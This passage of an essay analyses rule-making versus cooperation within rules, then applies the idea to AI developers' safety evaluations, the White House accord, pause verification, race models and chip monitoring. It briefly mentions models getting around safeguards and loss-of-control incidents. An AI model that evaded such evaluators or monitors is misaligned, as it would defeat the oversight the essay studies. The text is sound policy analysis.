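Cara joins because she gets 3 inside the pact and 2 outside it. Nobody threatens her, and an observer who arrived after Ann and Ben had signed would see a Pareto improvement, since all three gain when she joins. But she had 5 before the pact, and Ann and Ben no longer offer her that option.

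Ann and Ben cooperated with each other to change the rules. They did not cooperate with Cara, who could only decide how to play the game they had left her. In his abstract, Fearon refers to better collective results, and by one measure the pact produces them, because the three payoffs now add up to 17 instead of 15. But the pact is not a Pareto improvement on the original situation. Whether a change of rules counts as cooperation over the rules therefore depends on whose payoffs we include and which earlier situation we compare it with.

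This power depends on three features of the example. First, Ann and Ben gain from their pact even if Cara stays out. If the pact without her gave each of them only 4, she could refuse to join and they would have no reason to sign it. Second, the pact hurts Cara if she stays out. If she still had 5 outside it, they would have to offer her at least 5 to join. Third, Cara cannot make the first pact herself. If she could, she might offer Ben better terms than Ann does and leave Ann outside.

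If Cara could veto any pact, the terms would change, but the deal could still go ahead. Ann and Ben could give her 2 out of their combined 14, leaving her with 5 and each of them with 6. Ann and Ben would then get all of the gain, but nobody would lose. Without a veto, Cara has to accept anything that leaves her with more than 2. The threat to go ahead without a state can therefore determine who loses from an agreement, as well as end the long standoffs that Fearon describes.

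Moe's *Power and Political Institutions* draws on research into agenda control, which works in a similar way inside a country. Say a school board wants as large a budget as possible, while most voters want 100 and dislike a shortfall as much as an excess of the same size. The voters can only accept the board's proposal or reject it and get a fixed fallback. If the fallback is 60, the board can get them to accept almost 140, and if it is 20, almost 180. The voters approve the budget freely in both cases, but the worse the fallback, the further the result is from what they wanted.

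### Did the joiners really lose?

Trade pacts are a likely source of go-it-alone power. *Regional Integration* describes them as combining free trade among the members with protection against everyone else. An outsider can lose even if the members never raise a tariff. Suppose Cara can deliver a machine to Ann for 100 and Ben can deliver one for 110, and Ann charges both a tariff of 20. Ann's importers buy from Cara, because her machine costs them 120 and Ben's costs 130. If Ann and Ben then abolish tariffs between themselves, Ben's price falls to 110 while Cara's stays at 120, so Cara loses the sale to Ben. This would still meet GATT's condition for free trade areas, which was that members did not raise their barriers to others.

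Gruber applied his argument to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994. Mexico's president, Carlos Salinas, at first rejected free trade with the United States. The United States and Canada then brought their own free trade agreement into force, and Salinas reversed his position in 1990. On Gruber's reading, the agreement between the United States and Canada took away the situation Mexico had preferred.

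But Salinas also had reasons of his own. *No Turning Back*, a study of trade integration in North America, agrees that the deal between Canada and the United States prompted Mexico's request. It adds that Mexico wanted to "lock in" ambitious market reforms and was willing to give up the concessions that developing countries usually receive. Mexico had started to open its economy and had joined GATT before its northern neighbours signed their agreement, which suggests that it was not simply reacting to them. Salinas's earlier refusal still supports Gruber's explanation, and both explanations may be partly right.

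Even if the lock-in explanation is right, some Mexicans could have lost from NAFTA. A president locks in reforms because a later government might want to undo them. Salinas could gain from NAFTA because it constrained his successors, and the Mexicans who would have voted for a different policy were not represented in the negotiations. Treating Mexico as a single player with a single payoff hides such losses.

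The founding of the World Trade Organization (WTO) is a clearer case of states deliberately removing the option of keeping the old arrangement. In the Uruguay Round, many developing countries resisted new rules on patents and services. The United States and the European Community put all the agreements into one package and then withdrew from the old GATT treaty, so a country that refused the package would lose the access to their markets that the treaty had guaranteed. The legal scholar Richard Steinberg described the manoeuvre in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002). GATT worked by consensus, but a veto over the new package was worth little to a country that could not stop the others from leaving the old treaty. The package also promised developing countries better access for their textiles, so they did not necessarily end up worse off than before.

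Gruber (2005), in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, returned to the European Monetary System, which limited movements between European currencies from 1979, and to the monetary union that succeeded it. He now looked at how such institutions work internally, and was struck by their flexibility. Italy, for example, entered the system with permission to let its currency move by 6 per cent in either direction, although the usual limit was 2.25 per cent. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal would explain such leeway by uncertainty about economic conditions. Gruber asks whether it comes from unequal power and the risk that a member's government will change. A founder might give a reluctant partner some leeway so that the partner's next government has less reason to cause trouble.

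In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of *Ruling the World*, Rosecrance credited Gruber with new insights into why states join institutions when balance-of-power considerations would favor staying out. He disagreed with Gruber's explanation of why institutions have become stronger and more numerous. Go-it-alone power may well explain why Cara signs, but Ann and Ben also need a reason to make their pact, and the gains that Keohane described could be that reason.

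Keohane had never claimed that institutions benefit everyone equally. He wrote that hegemony depends on a kind of "asymmetrical cooperation", which a successful leading state has to support and maintain. A founder that needs others to keep taking part cannot push their share below what they could get elsewhere, so outsiders are best protected by having a good alternative. In 1960 Britain and six other countries outside the European Economic Community tried to create one by founding their own free trade association, but the next year Britain applied to join the Community.

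## Can the rules be separated from the game played under them?

Ann and Ben's pact could hurt Cara only while both kept to it. If Ann could have gained by trading with Cara on the side, and Ben could not have made her regret it, the pact would have changed nothing. Many economists and political scientists conclude from cases like this that a rule binds people only if they have reasons to follow it and to punish those who don't, so adopting a rule is one more move in a larger game they are already playing. If that is right, designing rules is a roundabout way of selecting an equilibrium, and cooperation over the rules is not distinct from cooperation within them, as Fearon holds it is.

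### Rules on paper

In *The Rules of the Game*, Shepsle (2016) contrasts two accounts of institutions. The economic historian Douglass North described them as "humanly devised constraints", took them as given and asked how people behave under them. The political scientist Randall Calvert described an institution as "an equilibrium of behavior in an underlying game", in which nearly everyone has reason to do their part nearly all the time, as long as nearly everyone else does theirs. Shepsle used North's approach in his earlier work, but he points out that it leaves out people who break or rewrite the rules.

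One of his examples is the United States Senate. Its rules carry over from one Congress to the next, and ending debate on a rule change takes a two-thirds vote, so formally just over a third of the senators can block a change indefinitely. In 2010 Shepsle imagined a majority leader who gets around this by announcing that every newly elected Senate is a new body, free to adopt its rules by simple majority. The minority objects, the Senate votes on the objection, and the majority wins. In 2013 a real majority did something similar, voting 52 to 48 to let a simple majority end debate on most nominations. The text of the rule stayed the same, but it had protected the minority only as long as the majority chose to respect it.

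Greif and Kingston make a related point about traffic. If a law told women to drive on the right and men on the left, a driver who expected everyone else to obey it would still have no safe side of the road. When everyone drives on the right, each driver does so because the others do, whatever the law requires.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who won a Nobel Prize in 2007 for his work on mechanism design, had a similar worry about his own field. In an interview with Twin Cities Business, he distinguished a game in which people make only legal moves from "the true game, the one like real life", in which some of them cheat. A designer therefore has to write rules for people some of whom will try to break them. Inspectors and judges are also players in the true game, and some of them take bribes. Hurwicz asked who guards the guardians. Hiring more inspectors to watch the first ones doesn't solve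 the problem, because the new inspectors could take bribes too.

Myerson's *Fundamental theory of institutions* (2009) reviews Hurwicz's theory of how a larger game can enforce an institution, and suggests an alternative that leaves room for focal points. Myerson looks for sets of strategies that people have no reason to leave if they expect everyone else to stay within them. If a society has several such sets, a constitution can draw everyone's attention to one of them, much like the clock in the railway station.

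Binmore (2006) argues in *Why do people cooperate?* that players can police one another. He describes a social norm as "an equilibrium selection device". In a small village, watching the neighbours takes almost no effort, and anyone who keeps treating an outcast as a friend risks becoming an outcast too. Binmore cites the anthropologist Jean Ensminger, who had members of the Orma, an East African people, play a game in which each could contribute to a common fund. They gave generously, although nobody could punish those who gave nothing. Her assistants had recognised the game as *harambee*, the custom of collecting money in the village for projects such as a school, and villagers do enforce those contributions. Ensminger reports that national and regional collections of the same kind are corrupt.

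To test the objection, suppose that no court collects Ann and Ben's fine for defecting, and that a refusal to pay ends all cooperation. The fine must be at least 2 to deter a defection. But a defector who refuses to pay loses 2 in every later round, which is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, so she will never pay more than that. If δ is 0.4, she will pay at most 1.33, which is too little to deter her. A fine of 2 works only if δ is at least 0.5. Permanent retaliation has the same threshold, so the fine does not help anyone who could not already cooperate.

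Even if designing rules is only equilibrium selection, a good design can be worth about half as much again to Ann and Ben as a bad one. With a δ of 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in each round, permanent retaliation cut the value of cooperation from 30 to about 20.5. Suppose the accused player instead pays the other a fine of 3 and they carry on cooperating. If false accusations fall equally on both, the payments cancel out on average and each player keeps the full 30. The fine gives Ben a reason to accuse Ann falsely, though, so they would also need to agree on what counts as evidence.

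### Choosing before anyone knows who will benefit

The economist James Buchanan thought choosing rules was a different kind of choice from playing under them. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), he and Gordon Tullock argued that people who adopt a constitution cannot tell which side they will be on in later disputes. They may therefore agree on a rule even though they would never agree how to settle each dispute.

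Suppose Ann and Ben will each build a mill on the same river and draw lots for the upstream site. Without a rule, the upstream owner takes all the water and earns 7, while the other earns nothing. If they share the water, each earns 4. Before the draw, each can expect to earn 3.5 on average without a rule, so both vote to share. After the draw, the upstream owner would vote against sharing. Ann would vote against it even before the draw if she thought her chance of getting the upstream site was above 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

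Uncertainty explains why they agree on the rule, but not why the upstream owner keeps to it when she could earn 7 by ignoring it. They still need a court, or enough future dealings to deter her from breaking it. Buchanan's argument therefore gives people a separate motive for choosing rules, but leaves open who enforces them.

It also conflicts with Fearon's prediction about durable rules. Buchanan expects a more durable rule to be easier to agree on, because nobody can foresee whom it will favour in thirty years, while Fearon expects it to be harder, because better terms are worth more when they last longer. Which effect is stronger should depend on how much the parties can foresee. If a border moves ten miles east, everyone knows who has lost the land, but two governments choosing a procedure for appointing arbitrators may have no idea which of them will need it more. Bearce, Eldredge and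 Jolliff found that agreements without an expiry date took twice as long to negotiate, which fits Fearon better, at least for the average treaty.

### Rules that change slowly

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how fishers, farmers and herders manage shared resources. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she distinguished three levels of rules. In a fishing village, operational rules might settle where and when each boat may fish. Collective-choice rules settle how the village changes them, for instance by a vote at a yearly meeting. Constitutional rules settle who makes the collective-choice rules, and so who has a say in running the meeting.

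Ostrom observed that higher-level rules are usually harder to change. A fisher deciding where to fish today can therefore treat the village's rules as fixed, although he may help to change them at the next meeting. This is compatible with Calvert's account, because a rule can depend on people's willingness to uphold it over decades and still be a constraint that no single fisher can change today.

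The rules can then be separated from the game only to the extent that they change more slowly than the play under them. For most of the time since 1949, someone predicting whether a bill would pass the Senate could treat the rules on debate as fixed, because attempts to change them kept failing. That assumption would have been wrong on the day in 2013 when the majority changed how those rules worked. A coup can also replace a constitution overnight, while a custom about fishing grounds may last for generations.

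### Satellites and inspectors

Some changes alter a game regardless of what the players expect. Suppose Ann and Ben have a δ of 0.7 and each needs four rounds to discover that the other has defected. Cooperation then requires a δ of at least 0.84, so no promise, norm or focal point can sustain it. If a satellite lets them see each other's moves immediately, the threshold falls to 0.5 and cooperation becomes possible. They may still fail to cooperate, because permanent defection remains an equilibrium. But the satellite adds a new equilibrium, whereas the fine that no court collected only helped them choose among existing ones.

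A defender of the objection could describe a larger game in which launching the satellite is a move. That game also has fixed features, such as how much a camera can see from orbit, and these are not equilibria of any game. Calvert's own definition of an institution as an equilibrium requires an underlying game. We therefore always have to draw a line between rules and play, though where we draw it depends on how much of the world we include in the game.

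Technology is often useful only when there is an agreement on its use. In the SALT I agreements, each superpower promised not to interfere with the other's means of verification, and it kept that promise only because it feared losing its own satellites.

### A trade deal and a feud

When Ann and Ben choose between deals *x* and *y* in Fearon's 1998 model, they can be read as selecting an equilibrium through the war of attrition rather than changing the game. The chosen deal does set the payoffs from cooperating, but no outsider enforces it, and Ben could have opened his market to any degree before he and Ann agreed on anything. The agreement changes how far he opens it and what Ann will treat as cheating.

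Shortening the detection lag is different. In the example where cheating brings 20 a year, each state loses 5 without a deal and *r* is 0.1, no deal lasts if detection takes three years. If Ann and Ben let in inspectors who cut the lag to one year, every deal becomes enforceable, including each side's favorite. An arms treaty that limits missiles and provides for inspections therefore combines both kinds of cooperation.

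Fearon and Laitin (1996), in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, describe an arrangement that looks even more like an institution. They observe that peace between ethnic groups is far more common than large-scale violence, and their model has two main ways to keep the peace. In a spiral equilibrium, people behave because they fear that a dispute between two individuals would spread rapidly to others in both groups. In an in-group policing equilibrium, people ignore a wrong by someone from the other group because they expect that group to find and punish the culprit itself.

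The groups' losses can depend heavily on which equilibrium they are in. Suppose each group has 100 members, and in a breakdown between the groups every member loses 2 a round for ten rounds. Someone tempted to cheat would lose 20 in a breakdown, and his own group could deter him equally well by making him alone lose 20. But if he cheats anyway, or people wrongly believe that he has, the two groups lose 4,000 in total from a breakdown, but only 20 if his group punishes him instead.

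In-group policing may involve elders, courts and formal penalties, but it is an equilibrium of the same game as the spiral. If the leaders of the two groups agree that each group will discipline its own members, they may prevent many feuds without changing anyone's available actions, information or payoffs. By those criteria they are cooperating within the rules, though the people involved might well say they had founded an institution. If the leaders also introduced identity papers so that victims could name the culprit, they would change what people know, which would be cooperation over the rules.

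In *The Normative Infrastructure of Cooperation*, a talk at the same workshop as Fearon's, Gillian Hadfield argued that reciprocity between pairs cannot account for human cooperation. In her view, cooperation depends on third parties who enforce rules and on communities that punish violators together. The culprit's neighbours in Fearon and Laitin's model are third parties because they were not involved in the original dispute. But they are also players with their own interests, so third-party enforcement can come from within the game.

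### Rules that the players choose

If design and play were independent, a rule would work equally well whether the players chose it or someone else imposed it. Carpenter (2000), in *Negotiation in the Commons*, had 70 students play five rounds of a game, changing partners after each round. The game was modelled on two lumberjacks who can each replant the trees they fell or leave the replanting to the other. In the first four rounds, each player got $3 if both cooperated and $2 if both defected, while a lone defector got $4.20 and the other player got nothing. Some of the students played for course credit instead of money. Cooperation fell from 26 per cent in the first round to 11 per cent in the fourth.

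Before the last round, one student in each pair proposed one of five payoff tables, and the other could accept it or keep the old one. Thirty of the 35 proposers chose the table that protected cooperators most, under which both players got $3 even if only one of them cooperated. Cooperation rose to 81 per cent, and everyone who played under that table cooperated. Two of the other proposers chose a table that would have raised the reward for cheating a cooperator to $4.60.

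Carpenter's experiment shows that people who have experienced a bad game will often choose a better one, but it doesn't show that choosing the game affected how they played. Under the most protective table, a player could never lose by cooperating, so the students might have cooperated just as readily if Carpenter had imposed that table. He did not test this.

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, made that comparison with 276 students in groups of four. The students first played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, changing partners within their group. Each player earned 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator 10. Cooperation fell from 32 per cent in the first round to 7 per cent in the tenth. Each group then voted on whether to deduct 12 points from anyone who defected against a cooperator.

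This fine reduces the reward for defecting alone to 48, just below the 50 from mutual cooperation, and so turns the game into a Stag Hunt. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and cooperating is risky because it has the higher expected reward only if the partner is at least 94 per cent likely to cooperate.

A computer decided at random whether to count each group's votes. If it ignored them, it also decided at random whether to impose the fine. The students learned whether they had the fine and whether their vote had decided the matter, but not how the others had voted. These are the rates of cooperation in the next round among students who had the fine:

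| | The group's vote decided | The computer decided |
|---|---|---|
| **All students** | 72% | 50% |
| **Students who voted for the fine** | 82% | 58% |
| **Students who voted against it** | 41% | 42% |

The figures for all students exaggerate the effect of voting, because groups that adopt a fine contain more people who wanted it. Comparing students who voted the same way removes this bias. Those who had voted for the fine cooperated much more when the vote had decided whether to adopt it, although the payoffs were the same. At first, those who had voted against it behaved the same whether or not the vote had decided.

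Dal Bó and colleagues used these figures to work out why cooperation was 55 percentage points higher in groups that had voted for the fine than in groups that had voted against it. They attribute about 36 points to the fine itself, 14 to the fact that the group had chosen it, and 4 to differences between the people in the two sets of groups. So most of the gap came from the new payoffs, but some came from how the rule was adopted.

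One possible reason is that students learn from a successful vote that others want to cooperate. To check this, Dal Bó and colleagues ran further sessions with 148 new students and told them whether at least two members of their group had voted for the fine. Among supporters of the fine who knew it had at least two votes, 62.5 per cent cooperated when the computer imposed it, still well below 82 per cent. The researchers estimate that this information accounts for only about a fifth of the difference.

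The evidence is weaker at the level of whole groups. In groups whose votes were tied, chance determined whether the fine came from the vote or the computer. Cooperation over the next ten rounds averaged 52 per cent when the fine came from the vote and 44 per cent when it came from the computer. But only 11 groups with tied votes received the fine, and a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

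Nearly half of the students (47 per cent) voted against the fine. That can be reasonable, because a student who expects everyone to keep defecting gains nothing from it. But students with higher mathematics scores were more likely to vote for it. Dal Bó's review of such experiments also includes a new one, which suggests that support for efficient rules may depend on how well people understand the situation.

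*The Democracy Effect* confirms the 2010 result with a different statistical method. It finds no such effect in an experiment in which people worked at a task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. We would expect this if voting works by changing what people think others will do, because those beliefs matter a great deal in a Stag Hunt but can be ignored by someone working alone. But the two experiments differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

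In all these experiments, the payoffs the players had chosen took effect automatically, and nobody could refuse to pay a fine or bribe the person collecting it. Villagers who make their own rules usually have to enforce them as well. Dal Bó and colleagues cite a study by the economist Pranab Bardhan, who found that farmers were less likely to break irrigation rules they had made themselves. But this may be because farmers who get on well enough to write their own rules are also the ones most likely to keep them.

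## What does the distinction show about cooperation among AI developers?

Like the farmers who wrote their own irrigation rules, AI developers have started to write their own rules. In 2025 and 2026 they tested each other's models, let outside evaluators work in their offices and signed an accord at the White House. Many of their employees also asked the American government to help develop ways to slow the technology down. Some of these steps change what developers know about each other or what they gain by cutting corners. Others change neither and work only if each company expects the rest to keep their word.

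### From pledges to inspections

Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated within the rules in August 2025, when they ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found some worrying behaviour in two OpenAI models, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models did less well against attempts to get around their trained-in safeguards. Neither company could penalise the other for refusing to take part, and because the models were already public, the companies learned little about what the other was building.

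In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development unilaterally, which also left the rules unchanged. A promise to pause regardless of what rivals do has the same weakness as unconditional cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because rivals can exploit it. A conditional promise is safer. An article in Lawfare describes a developer that is prepared to halt its most lucrative products if its competitors verifiably do the same. But as long as nobody can verify a halt, the developer can make this offer without having to stop anything.

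In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Nobody could punish either company for breaking its pledge. But an evaluator who can look inside a company and publish the findings changes what everyone else knows, so keeping the pledges could change the game the developers are playing.

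Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI so far. In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. The terms took some bargaining. Reuters had reported that both companies wanted a lot of control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Soni, in *Anthropic accorde à un évaluateur externe de METR un accès*, adds that METR may publicly dispute a redaction, and that Anthropic's other evaluators start with less access and fewer rights to publish.

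OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research, one of the four, has six people working inside the company for four months. They can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If other employees approach them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four evaluators can read the company's internal messages. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the programme but says it does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

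Apollo's terms do give it important protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions, so a rival reading the report would at least know where the gaps are.

Even an evaluator with full access might not be able to tell whether a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from a test beyond the setting of the test (WUSF, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Evaluators should find it easier to check whether a company ran a promised test than whether its model will behave well next year, so companies can more easily enforce an agreement on procedures than one on results.

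### Where does the White House accord belong?

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in outside auditors and have a board committee review the results. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out, though Trump called it "morally binding".

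On 3 December the signatories met officials and agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Like the clock in Schelling's railway station, these dates help the companies coordinate, because each now knows when to expect the others to act. They also make it easy to notice when a company is late.

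So far, the accord is mostly cooperation within the rules. A company that ignores it faces no fine, and the auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board, so rivals would learn from them only if the company published them. The law could also give the accord some force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is already investigating several AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices, and the agency might have a case against a company that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord.

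A weak common standard can also make it easier to retreat from a strong promise. OpenAI presented its November programme as support for its commitments under the accord, and thezvi notes that it did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The accord requires an independent auditor but does not require that the auditor have an employee's access. If the accord becomes the normal standard, a company can meet expectations while doing less than it promised.

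### Asking someone else to make the rules

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development. thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted to be able to change the rules later, which is the harder of Fearon's two kinds of cooperation.

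Developers have asked for binding rules too. In June Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in September. Ann and Ben agreed on a fine but had no one to collect it, and a law would provide that enforcement. But a company that asks for a law is still playing the old game until legislators pass one.

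The European Union already has such a law. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit is €1.5 billion. If that company could earn an extra €4 billion by skipping a safety test and releasing a model early, even the certainty of a fine would not deter it. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost the company much more than a fine.

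A government that imposes a rule on unwilling companies changes the game they are playing, but the companies have not cooperated. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what its attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If courts make such incidents expensive, every developer has more reason to prevent them, whatever it expects its rivals to do.

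American companies therefore have a possible planner above them, which states do not. But the American government is itself competing with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that American laboratories need to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Unlike the seller of the painting, who could set the rules of her auction without worrying about a rival auction, the government has to consider what China will do if American companies slow down.

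### What kind of race is it?

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave an early model of this contest in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will cause no disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus *s* wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

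Suppose Ann and Ben run the two teams, and both know that her capability is 0.2 higher than his. If Ann chooses a safety level of *s*, Ben can overtake her by choosing a level just below *s* − 0.2. Overtaking her is worth about *s* − 0.2 to him, while letting her win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). He lets her win only if *es* is at most 0.2, so the highest safety level Ann can choose and still win is 0.2/*e*. If *e* is 1, her safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. If *e* is 0.5, the risk is 60 per cent. If *e* is 0.2 or less, she can be completely safe.

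Good intentions don't help Ann here, because if she chose more safety, Ben would overtake her with an even less safe system. A contract that makes the winner give the loser a third of the prize could help. If *e* is 1, it lets Ann raise her safety level from 0.2 to 0.4. Her expected payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.27, and Ben's rises from 0 to about 0.13. Both would sign, and the risk of disaster would fall from 80 to 60 per cent. But once Ann has won, she has a reason to keep the whole prize, and a company that controls a transformative technology may be hard to sue.

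Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that information can make the race more dangerous. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and *e* is 1. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If both teams know both capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third. The risk of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because teams that discover they are close cut their safety sharply. Inspectors can help to enforce a pause, but if the companies had no agreement, inspectors could do harm by showing them how close the race was.

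In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety, and that responsible development might require them to solve a collective action problem. They identified five things that make cooperation more likely. Four are changes to the payoffs in Ann and Ben's Prisoner's Dilemma: a higher reward for mutual cooperation, a smaller loss for a lone cooperator, a smaller gain for a lone defector and a worse result when both defect. The fifth is trust, which doesn't change the payoffs and is enough only if a company that trusts its rivals would rather cooperate than exploit them.

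Whether this is true of AI companies depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose Ann and Ben get 0.5 each if both hold back. If only Ann races, she wins a prize of 1 unless she causes a disaster, which happens with probability *d*. Racing alone is worth 1 − *d* to her. If she thinks *d* is 0.1, she prefers to race even when she is sure Ben will hold back. If she thinks *d* is 0.6, she holds back as long as she expects him to. Both may still race if each fears the other will, since a developer that holds back while the other races gets nothing.

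Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence is like a Stag Hunt, a problem of trust that the two countries could solve by reassuring each other. They think the usual reason for racing, that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, also implies a high risk of war and of losing control of the AI.

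Their argument works only if both sides see the danger. If Ann thinks *d* is 0.6 and Ben thinks it is 0.1, Ben will race however much she reassures him, and she will race because she expects him to. Evidence about the risk could then do more for cooperation than any promise. So could a penalty of more than 0.4 for racing, which would change Ben's choice even if he still thought *d* was 0.1.

### How quickly must someone notice a violation?

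Suppose Ann and Ben agree to pause training more powerful models. Fearon's condition for an enforceable deal can show roughly how fast monitoring has to be. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured these payoffs.

Suppose the pause is worth 1 a year, which Ann and Ben share equally. Secretly training a new model gives a cheater 2 a year until the other side responds, after which both go back to racing and get −0.2 a year each. For the pause to hold, the discount rate *r* times the lag before the response must be no more than ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.38. At a discount rate of 0.5, a payoff a year away is worth about 61 per cent of what it would be worth now, and violations must be discovered within about nine months. At a rate of 2, it is worth about 14 per cent, and the limit is a little over two months.

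A discount rate of 2 would be absurd for most companies. But it fits a developer that expects someone to win the race within six months on average, and so gives little weight to anything later. This table shows the longest lag that the pause can survive if one assumption changes at a time:

| | Discount rate of 0.5 | Discount rate of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Original assumptions** | 9.2 months | 2.3 months |
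| **Cheating brings 5 a year** | 3.5 months | 0.9 months |
| **One developer gets only 0.2 of the benefit** | 4.8 months | 1.2 months |
| **Racing costs each developer 2 a year** | 23.5 months | 5.9 months |

Developers who fear the race more can tolerate slower monitoring during a pause, because the threat of resuming the race frightens them more. They need faster monitoring if they expect the race to end soon, so a warning that powerful AI is both dangerous and close has mixed effects on a pause.

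Any time inspectors spend arguing about their findings adds to the lag. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, which is not meant to police a pause, lasts four months. If an inspection of that length reported only at the end, it would be fast enough under the original assumptions at a discount rate of 0.5 but too slow at a rate of 2.

### Watching the chips

Inspectors can try to detect a large training run by the computing power it uses. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. It could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on advanced models, in about 29 days. If detection lagged by 2.3 months, the company could finish two such runs before anyone responded.

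In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways states could check compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. A violator would have to defeat several at once. But many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested, so states could not rely on all six today.

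Embedded evaluators are an early form of the human approach. They can ask what a group of chips is doing and notice that a team has stopped coming to meetings, which a device attached to a chip cannot do. OpenAI's limits on whom its evaluators may talk to would matter a lot during a pause, because the people who know about a secret project might not be on the approved list.

Chips are also an imperfect measure of progress. If researchers halve the computing power needed for a given result every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. A fixed limit would then allow much more capable models. The parties could keep lowering the limit, but would have to negotiate each reduction.

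### Who slows down, and from when?

Suppose Ann is six months ahead of Ben. If both stop today, she keeps her lead. If they agree on a ceiling that she has already reached, he can work for six more months and catch up. Either pause may be better than racing, but Ann and Ben will disagree about which to adopt.

They also have to choose a reference date for the limit. If they limit each company to the chips it has when they sign, both have a reason to buy as many as they can beforehand. Talks about a future limit can then speed up the race they are meant to slow. An earlier date would remove this incentive, but it would disadvantage whichever company had grown most since then.

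Fearon's war of attrition gives a rough estimate of the delay. If one version of the pause gives Ann 0.75 of the benefit, the other gives her 0.25, and the cost of racing is still 0.2, the average wait in his slowest equilibrium is about 13 months at a discount rate of 0.5 and a little over three months at a rate of 2. Impatient developers settle sooner, but they are impatient because they expect the race to end sooner. If the whole discount rate comes from the chance that someone wins, the probability that the race ends before they agree is about 36 per cent at both rates.

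A government could shorten this standoff by choosing the terms itself, though each company would then lobby for its preferred version. The developers could also agree first on tests, incident reports and evaluators, which give rivals less to fight over than a halt does. They have begun to do so. If monitoring is already in place when the harder talks begin, the companies will have one less thing to negotiate.

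### When one violation is enough

Permanent retaliation deters Ann only if Ben can still retaliate. If a secret training run gave her a decisive lead, she would not care that he had stopped cooperating.

Fearon's condition can include this possibility if we add a chance *q* that a violation is decisive and the cheater gets 2 a year forever. With the original numbers, a *q* of 20 per cent cuts the longest tolerable lag from 9.2 to 3.8 months at a discount rate of 0.5, and from 2.3 months to one month at a rate of 2. If *q* is above about 32 per cent, the pause fails however quickly Ben notices a violation. Above that level, better inspectors can help only if they catch the preparations before the violation gives anyone the lead.

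Ann then has the same commitment problem as a rising state. She could promise to share what she gains, but Ben has little reason to believe her.

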